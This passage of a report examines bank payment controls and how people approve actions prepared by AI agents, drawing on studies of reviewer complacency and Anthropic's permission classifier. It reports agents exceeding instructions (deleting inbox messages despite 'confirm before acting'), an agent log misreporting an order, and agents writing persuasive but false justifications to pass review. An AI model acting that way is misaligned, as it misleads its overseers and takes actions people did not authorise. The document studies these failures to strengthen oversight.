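Deutsche Bank's column has the most unknowns because little about the payment is public. Having a second person retype the amount would have exposed the error if that person worked from an instruction showing the net figure, but someone who looked up the trades might have typed the gross figure too. A size limit should have caught $6 billion, but the bank may already have had one. Nobody has reported whether the fund received a notice or what money the bank expected from it that day. Displaying the total would only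 have repeated the figure the employee had entered. Screening looks more promising, if the program compared the payment with the fund's earlier end-of-day payments rather than with the size of its trades.

Re-keying would have caught the $81 trillion credit if the second person had started with an empty amount field. If they had used the same back-up screen, with 15 zeros already filled in, they might have left the zeros there too. Comparing the credit with the original transactions would have shown $81 trillion against $280. But a statement of the cash leaving the bank would have correctly shown zero, because the credit was only a ledger entry. The same goes for the wealth unit's $6 billion. Reports do not identify the account that was to fund that transfer, so it is unclear whether comparing it with money received would have revealed an error.

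The last row, for automation, is less impressive than it looks, because "would catch" there means that the employee could not have made the same error if the new process worked as intended. The bank would have to find out whether the process does work that way.

### When a control creates a workaround

The $81 trillion credit began with a false alarm from Citigroup's sanctions screening. The screening worked as intended, but the bank had no good way to return a cleared payment to its normal route, so an employee used the back-up screen.

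The Revlon error had a similar cause, since Flexcube could not easily pay interest to only a few lenders. In both cases the ordinary process could not handle a legitimate payment, so people sent it by an unfamiliar method with weaker safeguards.

More controls will stop more correct payments, and staff will have to handle some of those on screens that few people know how to use. A bank that adds a limit or a comparison should decide in advance how staff will release payments stopped by mistake, and have them practise. The limit should also apply to payments released this way. Even a limit of $1 trillion on Citigroup's back-up screen would have been enough to stop the error.

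## People approving actions prepared by AI agents

Suppose the manufacturer's bank gives the maker's job to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model and other software to carry out a task in several steps. The agent reads the $2 million order, fills in the payment screen and adds a note: "Matches the order, ready to release." An employee reads the note and clicks "Approve". Programmers already work this way with coding agents, accepting or rejecting the commands or code changes the agents propose.

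The agent replaces the maker, and the employee both checks and approves the payment. If nobody else reviews it, the employee is the only person who can catch a mistake before release. Most research on this arrangement concerns code, where agents have been used longest, so its results apply to payments only by analogy.

### Banks that already work this way

BNY, a US bank that moves $2.5 trillion a day, had two kinds of AI agent, or "digital employee", in July 2025, one that fixed weaknesses in code and one that validated payment instructions, according to HR Grapevine (2025). It had more than 100 by October, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), and nearly 140 by May 2026, according to Microsoft's case study *The making of a Frontier Firm*. Each has a log-in, an employee number and a human supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output.

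According to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026), the first payments agent only checked and corrected country codes on cross-border payments. It read the address, used a mapping service to work out whether "York" was in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, and submitted the corrected payment for a person to review. Another agent drafts replies to clients who ask why a transfer hasn't settled, and a manager reviews each draft before it goes out.

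Microsoft reported that checks at BNY that used to take five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. Microsoft supplies BNY with software, so it has an interest in reporting good results. It gave no error rates and didn't explain what the reviewer sees or whether the 30 seconds include the review. If they do, the reviewer has hardly any time to look up the original instruction.

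BNY's managers track volumes, processing times, missed transactions and "approval outcomes" on a dashboard. When reviewers sent back some of the payments agent's work, the team concluded that the work was correct and the reviewers were used to the old way of doing things. The team may well be right, but unnecessary rejections are easy to see on a dashboard like this, while a mistaken approval counts as a success until someone finds the error.

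Agents in payments are still at an early stage, according to *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026). Jagdeep Sahota, a payments consultant quoted in Nacha's *How AI is Integrated into Modernized Payment Models* (2026), would not yet let a model decide to move money without a person involved. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) advised banks to work out how much they delegate, what an error would cost and who can intervene.

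### How an agent's note can prime its reader

The Revlon team's emails shaped what the payment's reviewers expected to see. An AI agent's note can do the same, and it will usually be fluent and complete.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that operated a web browser. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log recorded three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. Across three set tasks, participants working with the agent got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong.

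In a second study, another 12 people judged whether an agent's finished answer was correct, using one of three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Participants found the most errors with a summary organised around what the task required, which is similar to checking a payment by starting from the customer's order.

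The team then built an improved display and tested it on 12 more people. These participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. Still, a bank that judged a new review screen by its staff's speed and confidence could easily adopt one that didn't help them catch more errors.

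Anthropic avoided this problem when it built a classifier, a program that approves the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. The classifier sees the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes, but not the agent's explanations. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent could write a persuasive but wrong justification, such as that the user had already agreed. In Anthropic's tests, a version that also saw the explanations and the results of earlier commands did worse.

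This software check is independent in the informational sense. A bank could give its employees the same advantage by hiding the agent's entry and note until they had read the order. Reading the order first would take longer than reading the note, which is probably why few interfaces hide them.

### Many requests and few errors

People relax when a reliable colleague has already done the work, and they seem to do the same when a machine has done it. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 people search images of circuit boards for defects for about 90 minutes. The images were blurred, and participants sharpened a small area at a time with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked. Half worked alone, while the rest saw the marks of a robot that had supposedly inspected each board first.

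The robot was accurate until late in the session, when it missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five, while those who checked the boards after the robot found 3.3, about a fifth fewer. Both groups uncovered about the same amount of the boards and took about the same time, so the people working after the robot apparently looked at some of the defects without noticing them. A bank that recorded only whether its reviewers had opened every document would not detect this inattention.

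The participants never worked directly with the robot, as Robohub noted, and a robot that marks defects is much simpler than an agent that explains its decisions. The study most closely resembles a payment review in which the agent has left something out. It doesn't show how people respond to a wrong answer that the agent presents as correct.

Coding agents add many more requests. Claude Code can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described paying less attention as the requests became familiar, although another had grown more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were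 approved automatically.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Anthropic took this as a sign that many people click without reading, but an acceptance rate can't show whether people read the requests.

Suppose two reviewers each receive 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and each approves 97%. The first reviewer's 300 rejections include all ten harmful requests, and the second's include none. Their approval rates therefore don't show how well they catch harmful requests. A perfect reviewer would reject only the ten harmful requests and approve 99.9%.

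Telling the two apart requires counting how many harmful requests each reviewer received and how many they stopped, as with a bank's checkers. It also requires counting the safe requests they rejected, because anyone can stop every harmful action by refusing everything. The easiest way to get these figures is to plant harmful requests, as airports do with fake threats in X-ray images.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request from an AI coding agent, using 1,053 paid testers who worked with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier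 blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Since Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, we can work out what each added to the other:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been statistically independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. They refused six, perhaps because the commands the classifier missed also looked harmless to people. A person who reviews what a good automatic check has allowed may therefore add less than their own catch rate suggests.

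Anthropic was testing its own product, and its customers prefer fewer interruptions. The testers also had no project to protect, so they probably cared less than an engineer would about a real database or a bank employee about a real wire. The 13.6% catch rate is therefore better evidence that a rate can be very low than of what to expect in a bank. Low personal stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, because they were just as low at the start.

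### Whether the reviewer can predict the effect

The reviewers of the Revlon payment didn't know what FRONT and FUND controlled, so paying closer attention would not have helped them catch the error. People who approve an agent's commands often have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 reports of uninformative approval requests, which showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

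Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested people who, at least in principle, knew enough to check an AI agent's work. Each of 36 participants completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

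Programmers who were more skilled in the programming language fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For a bank, this suggests choosing reviewers for their knowledge of payments and the payment system rather than their experience with the agent.

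Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower review finds more errors.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the exact size of the drop means little, but it fits the observation that reviewers adjust to the errors they have recently met.

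Describing an action's effect plainly helps, but people still approve some actions that go beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had set it, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Every request described the action in everyday language, with the amount or recipient. Participants who had to approve or block each of the 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones.

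Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would welcome it. Twelve let the assistant read their private messages. Approving a wrong payment is usually more clearly a mistake, because the payment can be compared with an order.

| Study | What people reviewed | How common the bad actions were | Share stopped or fixed |
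|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands from a coding agent | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that passed its checks | Two of six tasks, plus two with visible failures | 39% |
| Yan, approving every action | An assistant's everyday actions | Seven of 18 | 59.6% |

People did worst in the study where bad actions were rarest, as the low-prevalence effect would predict. But the three studies differed in so many other ways that rarity may explain little of the difference in performance.

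### Where an agent differs from a human maker

Agents work faster than people can review. Suppose an agent repairs 3,000 payments a day. Checking them properly, at five minutes each, would take 250 hours, the daily work of more than 30 full-time employees. At 30 seconds each, it would take 25 hours. A bank that introduced the agent to save labour will be tempted to allow 30 seconds or less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can continue for a long time before a failure reveals it.

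The reviewers' knowledge may also fade. BNY's staff used to repair payments by hand and now spend more time on analysis and testing new tools. In a few years, the bank may not have many people who have repaired enough payments to recognise a bad repair.

An agent's errors are also more likely to repeat. A tired employee might put York in the wrong country once, but an agent that has misunderstood an address format will do so on every similar payment. A reviewer who sees the same country code each time may come to think it is right. But because the error repeats, a bank that carefully checks a small random sample of payments has a good chance of finding it and can then correct all the affected payments together.

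The fraud argument for maker-checker also changes, because it assumes that a dishonest maker fears exposure by a colleague, and an agent has no job to lose. The bank must instead make sure that the agent's log-in can enter payments but not release them. Telling the agent to ask first is not enough. Yan cites a researcher who instructed an agent to "confirm before acting", but it deleted messages from her real inbox.

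Before anyone approves a payment, an agent could run it in a copy of the bank's system and attach the result, which would have exposed the Revlon error. People could have done this too, but nobody tests hundreds of wires a day by hand, while an agent could test every one. The result has to come from the copied system, not the agent's own prediction, and the copy has to behave like the real system. In a simpler form of this check, Anthropic gives its classifier the current state of the files before a command that might erase unsaved work, so the classifier can assess what the command would destroy.

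Agents can also attach evidence with almost no effort, such as the customer's order, the borrower's receipt or a list of passed tests. The evidence is useful if it comes from a source that the agent didn't write and bears on the error in question. Otherwise, it may only reassure the approver. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had a passing test in front of them when they accepted defective code, and the pizza customer had a log. Multiple attachments that all derive from the agent's reading of the order amount to one piece of evidence.

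### What the rules require of the human

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act resembles maker-checker. It covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where two checks would be disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone it to December 2, 2027.

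The article does not apply to payments, but it is a useful comparison because it requires competence as well as authority and doesn't count the machine as one of the two checkers. In a bank, that would mean an agent as maker and two people checking its work. "Separately" suggests that each person should reach their own conclusion, but both will normally start from the match the system proposed, so their checks are at most independent of each other, not of the machine.

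Bank supervisors have focused on who is responsible. Raymond Chan of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority said the regulator would never accept a bank blaming a machine for a failure of internal controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). The regulator's earlier guidance on generative AI for customers stressed keeping a human in the loop, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *HKMA Stresses Accountability, 'Human-in-the-Loop' in Generative AI Banking* (2024).

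Singapore's central bank issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions on October 7, 2026. The requirements for oversight and risk management take effect a year later, and those for controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year after that, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Before the release, Fintech News Singapore reported that the guidelines would also cover AI agents. A separate industry paper, developed under one of the central bank's programmes, proposes how to authorise an agent's actions, when to involve a person and what to record at each decision, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*.

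Holding the bank responsible gives it a reason to make reviews effective. But a bank can also respond by putting an employee's name on every approval, whether or not that employee has the time and knowledge to find a mistake. Good records would at least let a supervisor see how long each review took and what the reviewer opened.

### Approvals that the customer signs

When the agent works for the customer, the bank's problem is knowing what the customer agreed to. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders told a 2026 conference that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. *Big Firms Bet on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Payments* (Atlanta Fed, 2025) describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in 2025, which replaces card numbers with tokens and uses passkeys (log-in credentials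 stored on the customer's device). These help establish who is paying but don't show what the customer understood.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are digital records that the customer signs cryptographically so that any later change can be detected. A customer who is present for the purchase signs a mandate for a specific basket and price, while one who wants the agent to buy something later signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline.

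A signed mandate limits a payment to what the approver signed, provided that the payment system refuses anything outside it. If Citibank's approver had signed a mandate to pay the lenders $7.8 million in total, and Flexcube had enforced it, the principal would have stayed in the bank whatever the FRONT field contained. But a signed mandate can still contain errors. If the agent drafts it for $20 million instead of $2 million and the customer signs without reading it, the bank will have strong evidence that the customer consented to the wrong amount.

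That proof could cost the customer money. CBA, the trade association for US retail banks, warns that legal limits on a consumer's liability for unauthorised transactions may not apply when an agent makes the payment. The law firm Freshfields (2026) considers it an open question who should pay when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. A signed limit would make it much easier to show that the agent had exceeded it.

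Mandates signed in advance also depend on people wanting to decide in advance. One of Yan's groups could set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When they were then asked about excessive actions one at a time, they approved 133 of 199. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% for people who decided on every action individually. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

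### Fewer approvals or approval of every action

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for asking people to approve fewer actions. Each request uses some of the reviewer's attention, so beyond a certain point, sending more actions for approval lets more dangerous ones through. Anthropic's data on its users are consistent with this. Users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Plans come up less often and are easier to judge as a whole. Some users presumably rejected a plan because they changed their minds, not because they found an error, but the rejections do show that people read the plans.

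Reducing the number of requests is unlikely to be enough, however. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. In Yan's third group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to a person. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no improvement on the 59.6% among those who reviewed all 18. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, but this group was no stricter even though seven of its ten requests should have been refused. If fewer approvals are to work, the improvement has to come mainly from what reviewers are shown and how well they know the subject.

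One argument for having people approve every consequential action is that an automatic filter can miss actions the user did not authorise. Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions. In most of these misses, it correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who wrote "Clean up the PR" had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, so they are well placed to catch such mistakes if asked and paying attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

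Someone also has to decide which actions are consequential. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The decision is easier for banks because they can sort payments by amount, whether the payee is new and whether they can reverse the transaction.

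A bank can require a person to approve every wire transfer without relying on that approval to catch errors. Approval is quick and makes a named person responsible. Software can compare every entry with the payment order and the money received, and skilled staff can review mismatches and a random sample. Because a bank eventually learns about many of its wrong payments, it can also measure how many its staff and its software each caught, and shift the work to whichever does better.
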